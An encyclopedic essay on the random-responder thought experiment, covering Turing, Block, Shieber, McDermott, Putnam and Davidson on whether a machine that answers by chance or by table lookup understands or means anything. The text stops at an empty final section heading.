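# The random-responder thought experiment: what a short conversation with a machine that answers by chance shows about understanding

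## The thought experiment and its versions

The random-responder thought experiment is an imaginary case in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. A judge types questions to a partner in another room. The partner is a machine that prints a random string of characters whenever a reply is due, regardless of what the judge types. The result is nearly always gibberish. But because the machine can produce any string, every reply could happen to be a good answer to the question just asked, convincing the judge that the partner is a person. The transcript would then be identical to one of a conversation with a competent speaker. The case therefore raises a doubt about how people decide every day, from a short conversation, that somebody understands them.

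A *random responder* is any system that produces its replies at random, independently of what anyone said to it. The *judge* is the person who questions the hidden partner, or reads the transcript, and decides what produced the replies. A reply is *sensible* if the judge accepts it as something a competent speaker might say at that point. A *lucky pass* is a conversation in which the judge happens to accept every reply from a random responder.

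The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) stated the case clearly in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. His machine answers an interrogator's queries with random keystrokes. By a chance he calls astronomically small, the keystrokes spell out plausible responses, and the interrogator takes the machine for a human being. Shieber used the case to argue that one successful conversation cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He did not present the idea as new, and remarked that people usually picture it with monkeys and typewriters. The name "random responder" has no known author, and the case itself, parts of which were in print by 1949, may have none either.

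### Turing's game and Jefferson's objection

The test that Shieber's machine passes by luck goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. In the first version of this "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version most later writers use, the hidden players are a machine and a person, and the interrogator has to say which is the machine.

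Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this forecast from the test itself, since anyone running the game can change the five minutes, the percentage and the number of exchanges. Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, adds that Turing offered success in the game as a criterion of thinking, not a definition. A machine that can think might still lose because it doesn't talk enough like a person.

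The rules of Turing's game allow a random responder. He restricted the game to digital computers, but he included computers with a random element, whose instructions might involve throwing a die and storing the number. He described such a machine playing the game in an odd passage about telepathy, for which he thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. The interrogator holds playing cards that the players can't see and asks each player to name the suit. A telepathic man gets 130 right out of 400. The computer "can only guess at random" and gets perhaps 104, close to the 100 expected by chance, so the interrogator identifies it. This is an early random responder in the literature on the test, though it only guesses suits, and it loses because 400 cards are enough to tell its score from the man's.

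The other early relative comes from a critic, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a 1949 paper in the *British Medical Journal*, he wrote that he would agree that a machine equals a brain only if it could produce a sonnet or concerto because of what it thought and felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". His example includes a random machine but no conversation. Nobody questions the machine, and a sonnet does not have to fit what someone else has just said. Jefferson also considers only two ways a poem might come about, feeling and chance, and leaves out the one that interested Turing, a machine that works by rule.

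Turing quoted the passage and gave two answers. The first was that, taken strictly, it means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and by the same standard nobody could be sure that other people think. He did not suppose that Jefferson wanted to go that far. His second answer was to question the poet, as examiners do in a viva voce (an oral examination) to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's imagined viva, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the sonnet, and the candidate answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance".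 He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, switched on from time to time.

The viva exposes a recording more reliably than it exposes a random responder. A recording has no relevant reply when the examiner asks about spring days. A random responder could in principle pass the viva, since its next string might be anything. Further questions make that less likely but never rule it out.

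Jefferson and Turing met again in a BBC radio discussion, "Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?", with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The catalogue entry for the typescript, *AMT/B/6* in the Turing Digital Archive, gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing described a test in which a machine pretends to be a man before a jury. He added that "each jury has to judge quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, because jurors would otherwise say "It must be a machine" every time without proper thought. This reason had nothing to do with machines passing by luck. Shieber nonetheless takes the remark, together with the 70 per cent figure, as a sign that Turing thought of the test as statistical and wanted more than a single pass. That seems a fair reading of the procedure, whatever prompted it, because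 a jury that judges many times is also much harder to fool by chance.

Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing, speaking on the radio, expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In his 1950 paper, he predicted fifty years for a much easier target, five minutes with an average interrogator.

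### Three machines that answer by chance

"Random" leaves open what the machine draws from, and the choice changes the case a good deal.

The machine in Shieber's version draws characters at random. If the judge types "What do you have for breakfast?", the machine prints something like "k;wq ztr9 ba" on an ordinary run and "toast, usually" on the lucky run. Chance has to supply the spelling, the grammar and the fit with the question. Shieber repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which the judge says "Let's see you talk nonsense". The machine would meet this request on almost any run, because gibberish is the right reply. The example shows that whether a string is sensible depends on the question it follows.

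A different machine draws whole sentences at random from a stock that somebody wrote beforehand. The judge asks "Are you married?" and it prints "Not as far as I know." The judge asks what that means and it prints "I would rather talk about something else." On another run, its first answer might have been "The train leaves at nine." Every reply is good English because a competent speaker wrote it, and only its fit with the question is left to chance. The writer can make a fitting reply more likely by filling the stock with evasions and vague remarks, which suit a great many questions, rather than timetable facts, which suit very few.

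The simplest version of the machine answers yes or no by flipping a coin. The judge asks "Should I sell the car?" and gets "No." The judge asks "Because of what it would cost to replace?" and gets "Yes." The judge supplied nearly all the content of this exchange, though it reads like advice from someone with a view about cars. A "No" to the second question would also have seemed reasonable, because the judge could have taken it to mean there was some other reason. Counting mistakes exposes the machine fairly soon when the judge already knows the answers, as with Turing's playing cards, but a request for advice has no answer key to check against.

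A random responder is defined by how it produces its replies, so a person can be one too. Someone who tossed a coin behind a curtain and called out the result would count as one while doing so, even though they could have answered properly.

### Random replies and fixed replies

A reply can ignore the question without being random. Maguire, Moser and Maguire point out in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* that their own article could in principle be the work of an algorithm selecting random characters, and that a person could chat for an hour over a video link and later learn that the other party was an old recording. The recording involves no random selection, since its words existed before the conversation began. The coincidence is that the living speaker happened to say things that the recording fitted. The paper also mentions a student who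 has learnt the answers to only those questions that come up in an examination, where the luck is again in which questions are asked.

A judge may be unable to tell a recording from a random responder in a single conversation. Several conversations might reveal the difference, since only the recording repeats itself. Even so, Turing observed that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, because a fixed rule, such as following the digits of π, can have a similar effect. The distinction still matters for counting successes, because a recording that suited one judge will tend to suit other judges who ask much the same things, whereas a random responder has to be lucky each time.

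The recording and the random responder both have zero *answer dependence*, the degree to which replies change with what the judge asks. This separates them from two similar devices. One is the lookup-table machine, an imagined computer that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Copeland, in the introduction to Turing's paper, traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who wrote in 1956 of a machine with "arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". Here "arbitrarily" seems to mean only that the designer is free to choose the responses, not that the machine picks them at random. The machine looks up the reply that belongs to the conversation so far, so a different question brings a different reply.

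The other device, described by Turing, does use chance. It is a digital computer that imitates a less exact calculating machine. When asked for the value of π, it chooses at random among five numbers from 3.12 to 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14. The choice is unpredictable, but all five numbers are options because the question was about π. A machine that chooses its replies at random is therefore not a random responder if the question determines which replies it can choose from.

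### What a lucky pass leaves open, and what "understanding" means

The case raises three questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether a lucky pass is possible. This is a matter of logic, and for the character machine a pass is possible as long as no string has a probability of zero. The second is how probable a lucky pass is, which has to be calculated from the machine, the length of the conversation and the strictness of the judge. The third is whether people find sense in random replies even when the replies are not unusually lucky, which only trials with real people can settle. This question arises because a reply counts as sensible when a judge accepts it. A judge who works hard to make sense of the replies reduces the luck the machine needs, and with a generous enough judge, a yes-or-no machine might normally pass without unusual luck.

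The writers quoted so far mostly discuss thinking or intelligence, not understanding. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, explains that "intelligent" in this debate means something like having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. Understanding a conversation is narrower. Here it means at least having *conversational capacity*, the standing ability to reply sensibly to whatever the judge might ask, including questions the judge never got round to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Descartes had already made this demand, holding that no mere machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence". The demand covers anything the judge might say, so a random responder that has just passed by luck does not meet it. Its next reply is as likely to be gibberish as its first was.

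Philosophers disagree about what understanding takes beyond this minimum, particularly whether it takes consciousness. Shieber collects some of the proposed requirements. John Searle asks for intentionality, the property of being about something, though Daniel Dennett suspects that Searle really means consciousness. Donald Davidson asks for semantics, a connection between words and what they mean. Block wants sufficiently rich information processing, and Dennett thinks Turing's test is strong enough as it stands. Jefferson's condition, that the machine must feel something, is among the most demanding. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before asking how well a machine could play the game. The dispute matters a great deal for a lookup-table machine, which would have conversational capacity up to its time limit and perhaps nothing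 else. It does not affect the verdict on a machine that only draws characters at random, because that machine fails to meet the minimum that all sides accept.

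## What a lucky conversation proves by logic alone

The mere possibility of a lucky pass refutes one view of how conversation and intelligence are related. Shieber sets out the reasoning behind the Turing test as two premises and a conclusion. The first two premises below are his, slightly reworded, and the other two describe the random responder.

1. If a machine passes the test, it has given sensible replies to what the judge typed.
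2. If a machine has given sensible replies to what the judge typed, it is intelligent.
3. A random responder could give sensible replies to everything a judge typed.
4. A random responder is not intelligent, even on the occasion when it does this.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that any machine that passes is intelligent. Premises 3 and 4 describe a possible machine that gives sensible replies without being intelligent, so premise 2 is false. The conclusion is false too, because the lucky machine passes the test.

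This argument works only if premise 2 is a claim about what intelligence is, which has to hold in every possible case. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that every machine that ever actually holds a sensible conversation is intelligent. That could be true even though a random machine could have held one, just as it could be true that everyone with a key to an office works there even though a thief could steal a key.

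### The occasional conception

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, which mostly describes what the judge is checking. Premise 3 follows from the machine's design, since any string it can print might come up, though someone could object that strings nobody meant are not replies. Shieber does not argue for premise 4 and only asks why random typing would count as intelligent. A defender of premise 2 could answer that the machine was intelligent while its luck lasted. But then it would have stopped being intelligent when it next printed gibberish, although nothing about the machine had changed.

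That leaves premise 2, the view that producing sensible replies on one occasion is enough for intelligence. Shieber calls this the *occasional conception*. He rejects it and calls it a straw man, because he knows of nobody, including Turing, who has held it.

People have attributed a similar view to Turing, though. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a popular reading of Turing that defines intelligence as passing the test whenever somebody gives it. Block objects that this treats a measuring instrument as infallible. Under that definition, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had failed for some irrelevant reason.

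The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in 1994, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his "argument from serendipity". According to the encyclopedia, an unintelligent machine might not be all that unlikely to succeed by luck in a single run, even a fairly long one with expert players. The encyclopedia replies that this counts against a test that a machine passes or fails once and for all, but not against one that judges repeat many times. Bringsjord's objection depends on how likely a lucky success is, whereas the argument from premises 1 to 4 works however unlikely it is.

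### A capacity to reply to anything

Anyone who wants to keep the test has to ask for more than one good conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block improves the behaviourist's definition before attacking it. He first requires a disposition to pass instead of an actual pass, because a machine can fail by accident and a pass "may have been accidental" too. He then requires sensible replies to a sequence of remarks "whatever they may be", so that the verdict does not depend on how clever the judge's questions were.

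Block's last change replaces disposition with capacity. A paralysed person isn't disposed to answer anybody, and a machine might keep quiet because it believed that talking sensibly was against its interests, but both may still have the capacity to answer. Shieber calls the resulting view the *capacity conception*, which holds that anything with conversational capacity is intelligent.

A random responder lacks this capacity even while it is passing by luck. If the judge had asked where it grew up instead of what it has for breakfast, nothing in the machine would have made it print the name of a town.

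Shieber says that defenders of the test think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked perfect Italian for an hour, it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency, since talking like that is what fluency is. Opponents think intelligence is more like a cold, which has a hidden cause that someone can lack while faking the cough. But a man who made random noises for an hour that happened to form Italian sentences would not be fluent even by the defenders' standard. Fluency is a capacity, so the defenders' own comparison gives them a reason to reject the occasional conception.

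An obvious objection is that a random responder *can* answer any question, in the sense that the right string might always come up. Block partly answers this in a footnote. He warns that the possibility of someone doing something doesn't show that they have the capacity to do it, because they might have had capacities that they actually lack. Surgeons could conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that does not give the actual Jimmy Carter the capacity to bear children.

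The example does not quite fit, because Carter would need an operation and the random responder needs no alteration. Block's main account fits better. It describes a capacity roughly as a set of statements of the form "if the system is in internal state *s* and receives input *i*, it emits output *o*". The internal state includes being awake, wanting to answer, or having working fuses. When a machine throws a real die for each character, no particular reply follows from its state and the question, so it satisfies none of these statements.

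A machine that reads its characters from a long printed table of random digits is harder to exclude. For any question, there may be some place in the table from which the next characters happen to spell a good answer. If "being at that place" counts as an internal state, the machine seems to satisfy a suitable statement for every question. We can rule this out by requiring a single state, specified before anyone knows the question, that works for every question. Being awake and willing to talk is such a state in a person, but no single place in the table is. Block admits that his account is sketchy about which internal states count, and this is one restriction it would need.

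Once the capacity conception replaces the occasional one, the random responder becomes a counterexample to the inference from passing the test to having the capacity, rather than to the later inference from sensible replies to intelligence. Shieber points out that longer or more frequent tests only change the odds of a *false positive*, a test result that credits a system with a capacity it lacks, and cannot rule one out. His own solution is statistical, and he agrees that no number of passes logically proves a general capacity.

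### A box that has only been right so far

Passing a test would not guarantee having the capacity it tests for, even if machines never did anything at random. Suppose a judge questions a closed box that answers yes or no to any string of characters, and wants to know whether it would answer every possible string correctly. The judge knows the correct answers and can choose each question based on earlier replies, but has to give a verdict after finitely many questions. Maguire and colleagues prove that every such judge gives the wrong verdict on some box.

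A judge who rejects every box is wrong about the one that always answers correctly. Any other judge accepts at least one box, *g*, after asking it questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. If *g* answered any of these wrongly, the judge was mistaken to accept it. If *g* answered them all correctly, we can pick a string *y* that the judge did not ask about and design a new box *f* that gives the same answers as *g* except on *y*, where it gives the wrong answer. In symbols, *f*(*y*) = 1 − *A*(*y*), where *A*(*y*) is the correct answer, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The judge puts the first question to *f* and gets the same reply as before, so asks the same second question, and so on to the end. The judge therefore accepts *f*, which is wrong about *y*.

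Suppose the box's task is to say whether a whole number is even. The judge asks about 3, 8, 20 and 41, gets "no", "yes", "yes" and "no", and accepts the box. A second box is right about every number except 56, which it calls odd. It gives the same four answers, so a judge who accepts the first box on this evidence must also accept the second. Asking about 56 would reveal the second box's error, but not that of a third box that is wrong only about 58.

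The proof allows any number of mistakes on the numbers the judge doesn't ask about. A box that is right about 3, 8, 20 and 41 and wrong about every other number would give the judge the same four answers. The proof therefore holds even if one mistake among infinitely many numbers seems too few to matter, especially in conversation, where people also misread sentences and get confused.

The proof depends on there always being another question to ask. If the judge only cared about the numbers from 1 to 100, a hundred questions would settle how a box with fixed answers responds. Block observes that the number of conversations people can type in an hour is also finite. An impossibly patient judge who could restart the box each time could therefore try them all. Even this judge could not be certain about a box that answers by tossing a coin, because it might get all hundred numbers right and then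 call 8 odd when asked again.

Maguire and colleagues quote Block as having stated their result informally, but he made a different claim. Their two boxes give the same answers to the judge's questions but different answers to some others. Block was interested in systems that would give the same answers to every possible question and still differ in whether they are intelligent.

### The lookup-table machine

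Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a lookup-table machine. A team of programmers lists every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keeps those that read as conversations in which one side's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew asked her to answer silly questions at a teletype. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues in this way. Its replies are sensible even though it picks strings at random, because the machine's side of every stored conversation is sensible.

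This machine has the capacity to converse for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until somebody learns his method. Shieber notes that Shannon and McCarthy had made a similar judgment in 1956, when they thought that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching the usual idea of it.

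The two imaginary machines are counterexamples to different claims. The random responder shows that replying sensibly on one occasion is not enough for intelligence, and that passing a test does not guarantee the capacity to reply sensibly. It doesn't count against the view that having this capacity is enough, because it lacks the capacity. If Block is right about the lookup-table machine, that view is also false, and whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

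Block's machine could also be a product of luck and still differ from the random responder. Block mentions in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Suppose random typing had once filled its whole table with sensible replies. The machine would need no further luck to answer sensibly whatever the judge asked, on any day, so it would have the capacity that the random responder lacks. Block's complaint that looking up strings is too elementary a process to count as thinking would still apply.

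The usual practical objection is that nobody could build such a table. In one estimate, Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, and a hundred sentences in an hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. The same reasoning defends the example of a lucky pass, which also only has to be logically possible.

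Some defenders of the test would rather change the definition again, to require a capacity for sensible replies that does not depend on an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block reports that Dennett told him he held such a view. Block answers that the new condition concerns what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. A random responder stores no replies and searches for none, so the new condition would not exclude it, and only the requirement of a capacity does.

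### McDermott's reply

Most people who hear about the lookup-table machine agree with Block that it is unintelligent, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott disagreed. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he argues that the table might be a rearranged version of an intelligent program, and if so, might be as intelligent as the original.

He sets three ground rules. The table must be exhaustive, because shortcuts that save space would make it a different program. It must not come from actors who imagine every conversation, because its replies would then be the actors' own replies, only delayed. The third rule is to leave open the possibility that some computer program correctly models a human mind, leaving aside conscious experience.

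The first rule makes the table enormous. Even if the judge can type only 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, McDermott estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For an hour with about fifty exchanges, he puts the whole tree of conversations at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points. Raising 10³⁶⁷ to the fiftieth power gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10²²²⁷⁸ from the 2014 version of his paper. The differences hardly matter, because all three figures far exceed his estimate of the volume of the observable universe, about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units physicists use.

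McDermott then starts from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha and changes it step by step. The original program reads a question, works out a reply from what it has stored, updates its store and waits for the next question. He first replaces "read a question and work out a reply" with a separate branch for every question the judge could type. Each branch handles one known question, so a programmer can work out the reply beforehand and put it there as a string. Making the same change for the second question, the third and so on turns the program into the lookup table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, this and this, print that". Programmers routinely make small changes of this kind to speed up software, and none of them affects what the program prints. McDermott asks at which step the program is supposed to have lost its intelligence.

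He also thinks people dismiss the table because they imagine a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and then attribute the clerk's ignorance to the whole system. In his view, we should compare a person with the whole system, including the table.

The step-by-step argument is weaker than it looks, because many changes have no sharp boundary and still end somewhere very different from where they began. McDermott's second rule also counts against it. If the table merely records the actors' thoughts when actors imagine the replies in advance, then it seems merely to record any thoughts the program has when a program works out the replies in advance. McDermott says the changes are mindless, but they include carrying out the program's reasoning for each possible question. His more modest conclusion, that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, is easier to accept,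 though he admits that even this depends on the third rule.

The random responder can't be defended in the same way. McDermott's table might be intelligent because a process that could count as thinking matched each reply to its question. In a random responder, no process connects the question with the reply. The encyclopedia suggests that Block's machine might deserve some credit because it at least processes information, but a machine that ignores the question does not even do that.

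### Other people, and evidence short of proof

The argument against certainty applies to people as much as to machines. A couple married for forty years have exchanged a finite number of sentences. It is logically possible that one of them produced every sentence by accident, or would have talked nonsense if the other had asked about something else. Maguire and colleagues observe that everything anyone has ever communicated to anyone else amounts to a finite string of symbols. If a finite exchange could give no evidence of intelligence, people could not recognise it in each other. Turing gave Jefferson a similar answer, that under a strict enough standard people could be sure only of their own minds. Maguire and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that people regularly decide somebody has a mind after a few minutes. He infers that exchanging a fairly small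 number of bits must be enough to make them reasonably sure.

The comparison is imperfect because someone who talks to a friend also knows that the friend has a human brain and learnt to speak as a child, while a judge at a keyboard has no such knowledge of the hidden partner. Block relies on this sort of knowledge when a critic asks how he can be sure that people are not lookup-table machines themselves. He answers that common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology count overwhelmingly against it. This evidence is also finite and proves nothing with logical certainty, but it gives people better grounds for trusting a friend's conversation than an unknown machine's.

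A test can therefore be useful without being conclusive. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think Turing claimed only that actual machines that do well in his game think, and made no claim about all possible machines. On their view, an imaginary counterexample does not refute him. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition, but does not see why the distinction between actual and possible machines matters. It matters a good deal for the random responder, because the mere possibility of such a machine refutes a claim about all possible machines, but only one that actually passes would refute a claim about actual machines.

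The philosopher James Moor similarly described the test in 1976 as a source of good inductive evidence. On his view, a judge who believed that a machine was intelligent would have to reconsider after learning that a person had been operating it by remote control. According to Shieber, the philosopher Douglas Stalker looked for the best explanation of the machine's success, and thought that following a computational procedure explained it better than intelligence did. Shieber doubts that anyone could rank "it is intelligent" against "it is looking up replies in a table" without assuming the answer, since both would lead to the same sensible conversation. Chance is much easier to rank, because a responder that draws characters at random would nearly always produce gibberish. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of a long and sensible conversation, although logic can't rule it out.

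## Whether accidental replies mean anything

A judge asks whether the bridge is open, and the character machine happens to print "No, it flooded last night." The judge understands this and takes another road. Nobody has informed the judge of anything, although the exchange looks like an ordinary question and answer. It is less clear whether the judge has misunderstood the reply, or understood it correctly and been wrong only about where it came from.

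To answer that, we need to separate what a sentence means in English, what a speaker means by it, and what a reader takes from it. Anyone who knows English knows what would make the sentence about the flood true, whether or not anybody has asserted it. In his 1957 paper *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that, roughly, speakers mean something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience, such as a new belief, partly because the audience recognises that intention. In one of his examples, a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X gives Mr X a reason for suspicion whether someone shows it to him or he finds it lying in a room. A drawing of the same scene gives him a reason only if he thinks somebody drew it to tell him something.

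Like the drawing, the machine's reply would give the judge a reason to believe there had been a flood only if someone who might know had meant to report one. The machine has no intentions, so by Grice's standard it means nothing by its reply, even if the bridge did flood.

A reader can take a sentence to mean something different from both what its words mean and what its speaker meant. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, recalls the Delphic oracle's prophecy that a great empire would fall if King Croesus crossed the river Halys. Croesus took this to mean the Persian empire, crossed the river and lost his own. People also readily find sense in random answers, so a judge's feeling of having understood a reply is weak evidence that anyone meant something by it.

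Philosophers and critics disagree about whether a string produced by chance counts as a sentence about a bridge.

### Putnam's ant

The philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of his *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), with an ant crawling across a patch of sand. By chance, its trail looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expected most people to agree, on reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. He gave the same verdict for a trail that happened to spell Churchill's name, since looking like a name is not enough to make marks refer to somebody.

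The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* describes the principle behind Putnam's argument as a "causal constraint", which holds that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. This is a necessary condition for reference, and it doesn't specify which connections are appropriate.

Putnam went on to describe a "Turing test for reference", in which a judge uses conversation to decide whether a partner's words refer to things. He thought a partner could pass this test without referring to anything. His example was a machine that turns sentences into other sentences and has no sense organs. It can talk about apples but could not recognise one, and it would talk the same way if apples ceased to exist. Two such machines could go on fooling each other after the rest of the world had disappeared. Putnam saw no more reason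 to think the machine's talk was about apples than that the ant's trail was about Churchill.

This machine can hold a conversation without relying on luck, yet Putnam denied that its words refer. If he was right, a random responder would not start referring to things merely because someone replaced chance with good rules.

The ant's trail could help someone who had never seen Churchill find him in a crowd, as a defender of the picture might point out, but only if that person had learned from another source that the trail looks like him. A stain on a wall could be just as useful. Ludwig (1992) raises a different problem in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*. He argues that Putnam's account, together with other assumptions in Putnam's argument, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. This is a serious difficulty for the theory of reference, but someone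 could reject the theory and still agree with Putnam about the ant.

The ant has neither a history with Churchill nor an intention to depict him, so we also can't tell from the intuition which of them matters. Someone who has seen Churchill many times might sketch his profile absentmindedly, and would then have the history without the intention. Later arguments about accidental words differ on much the same point.

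### The poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" written in the sand. The walker can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first. The walker must now attribute the writing either to some agent, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or to a mechanical process such as erosion. Knapp and Michaels claimed that if the walker chooses the mechanical explanation, the marks no longer seem to be words and only seem to resemble them. Later in the story, people in lab coats climb out of a submarine and cheer because their experiment has worked, so the walker can attribute the marks to an author and read them as a poem again.

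The example supports Knapp and Michaels's claim that finding any text's meaning is the same as finding its author's intention. Mitchell (1985) explains this claim in *Against Theory*, the book that collects their essay and its critics' responses. If they are right, marks that nobody intended have no meaning. This goes further than Grice's account of what speakers mean, which allows a sentence to have a meaning in English even when nobody means anything by it.

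The best reply appeals to the conventional meaning of the words. The walker could translate the stanza into French or notice its rhymes without knowing how it got there. English speakers share conventions about what "slumber" means, and those conventions seem to apply whoever or whatever produced the word. If number tiles fell on the floor in the order 7 + 5 = 13, a passer-by could fairly call the equation false, although nobody had made a mistake.

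According to Mitchell, one issue among the critics is whether a text gets its meaning from "its" author or only from "an" author. The wave's stanza has no author, but a reader can still ask what some author would have meant by it. Judges do something similar when they accept a random responder's reply as something a competent speaker might have said.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) challenges this reply. An expression can have a fixed meaning in English and still be used to make different claims on different occasions. In "No, it flooded last night", "it" could refer to the bridge or the road, and "last night" depends on when someone says it. A speaker's intentions settle which place and which night are meant. Since the machine intends nothing, the judge has to decide both alone.

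The paper also argues more generally that no expression would have a standing meaning without speakers' intentions and other attitudes. Words get their significance only from conventions, which are as arbitrary as eating with chopsticks, and English might never have existed if the Angles and Saxons had died out before reaching Britain. Suppose a judge asks the machine what it likes best and it prints "chat". An English reader will think of conversation and a French reader of a cat. A person who typed the word would normally have been using one of the two languages, but the machine was using neither.

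This argument shows that marks need conventions to mean anything, but not that each set of marks needs an intention of its own. A judge who reads the reply as English applies real conventions and understands what the sentence means under them. But when those conventions allow several readings, nothing makes one of them correct. *Against Against Theory* (2016), a blog post that attacks Knapp and Michaels's case against theory, compares interpretation to solving a maths problem, which has one right answer even if the solver misses it. The post takes the right interpretation to be what the writer intended. On that view, if a judge wonders whether "it" in the machine's reply meant the bridge or the road, there is no right answer, because the machine intended neither.

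### Davidson's demand for a history

In his 1990 essay *Turing's Test*, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked what a judge at a keyboard could learn about meaning. In his version of the test, the judge questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. He dropped Turing's comparison with a person because tricks can fool even a shrewd judge for a while, and because something might think without passing for human.

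Suppose the object's English is grammatical, its answers fit the questions and one another, and it seems to know about the world. Davidson dismissed chance in a sentence: "It would be too much to suppose all this is an accident." He thought the answers had to come from somebody who understood English and knew some facts, though that somebody need not be the object. A programmer might have connected the words with things and then given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case, Davidson thought, the judge would be right to find meaning in the replies but wrong to think the object meant anything by them.

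Davidson held that a reply has linguistic meaning only if it has a "thoughtful cause", which need not be the machine. If a lookup-table machine and the random responder print the same sentence, only the lookup-table machine's reply has meaning, because thoughtful programmers are behind it and no one's thought produced the other. Even then, the meaning is not the machine's own. Davidson therefore rejected the view that a sentence keeps its meaning however it came about.

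To find out whether the object itself means anything, Davidson wanted the judge to watch it respond to things they can both see. Even this might not be enough. He borrowed from Putnam the example of someone who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs, and who says "That's a dog" in front of a dog. This person's word "dog" applies to cogs, so the statement is mistaken. A computer with a camera might say "That's a dog" at all the right moments without having learnt the word from dogs or cogs, and Davidson saw no reason to think that it meant anything.

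Davidson's essay *Representation and Interpretation* describes a more extreme accident. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denied that it has thoughts, though its accidental origin was not his objection. He held that a thought about stars or squid has to trace back causally to stars or squid, and the copy has never had anything to do with either.

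The copy needs luck only once, when the lightning creates it. After that, it can answer whatever anyone asks, as could a lookup table produced by a cosmic accident. The copy might also acquire the history it lacks by living among people and learning from them, if Davidson's other remarks about artificial thinkers apply to it. A random responder could spend years among people without acquiring such a history, because nothing that happens around it affects what it prints next.

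*Davidson on Turing* (Kuczynski, 2005) argues that Davidson asked for too much. Kuczynski agrees that a copy of a man thrown together by a sandstorm could not think about Plato, and would be "shooting a blank" if it called Plato wise. But he thinks the missing connections would deprive it of some concepts, not of thought itself. He holds that a living brain in a vat could dream and do mathematics. It could also know what a leg is, since that only requires knowing what legs do. He finds it obvious that a copy of Einstein's brain would not belong in the same category as a rock or a cactus.

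That seems a good reason to say the copy thinks, but it doesn't apply to a random responder, because everything in Kuczynski's examples works like a human brain and lacks only the brain's past. The character machine does nothing between question and reply that could count as dreaming or doing mathematics. Kuczynski leaves open whether the machine in Turing's game can think.

### Ants, students and language models

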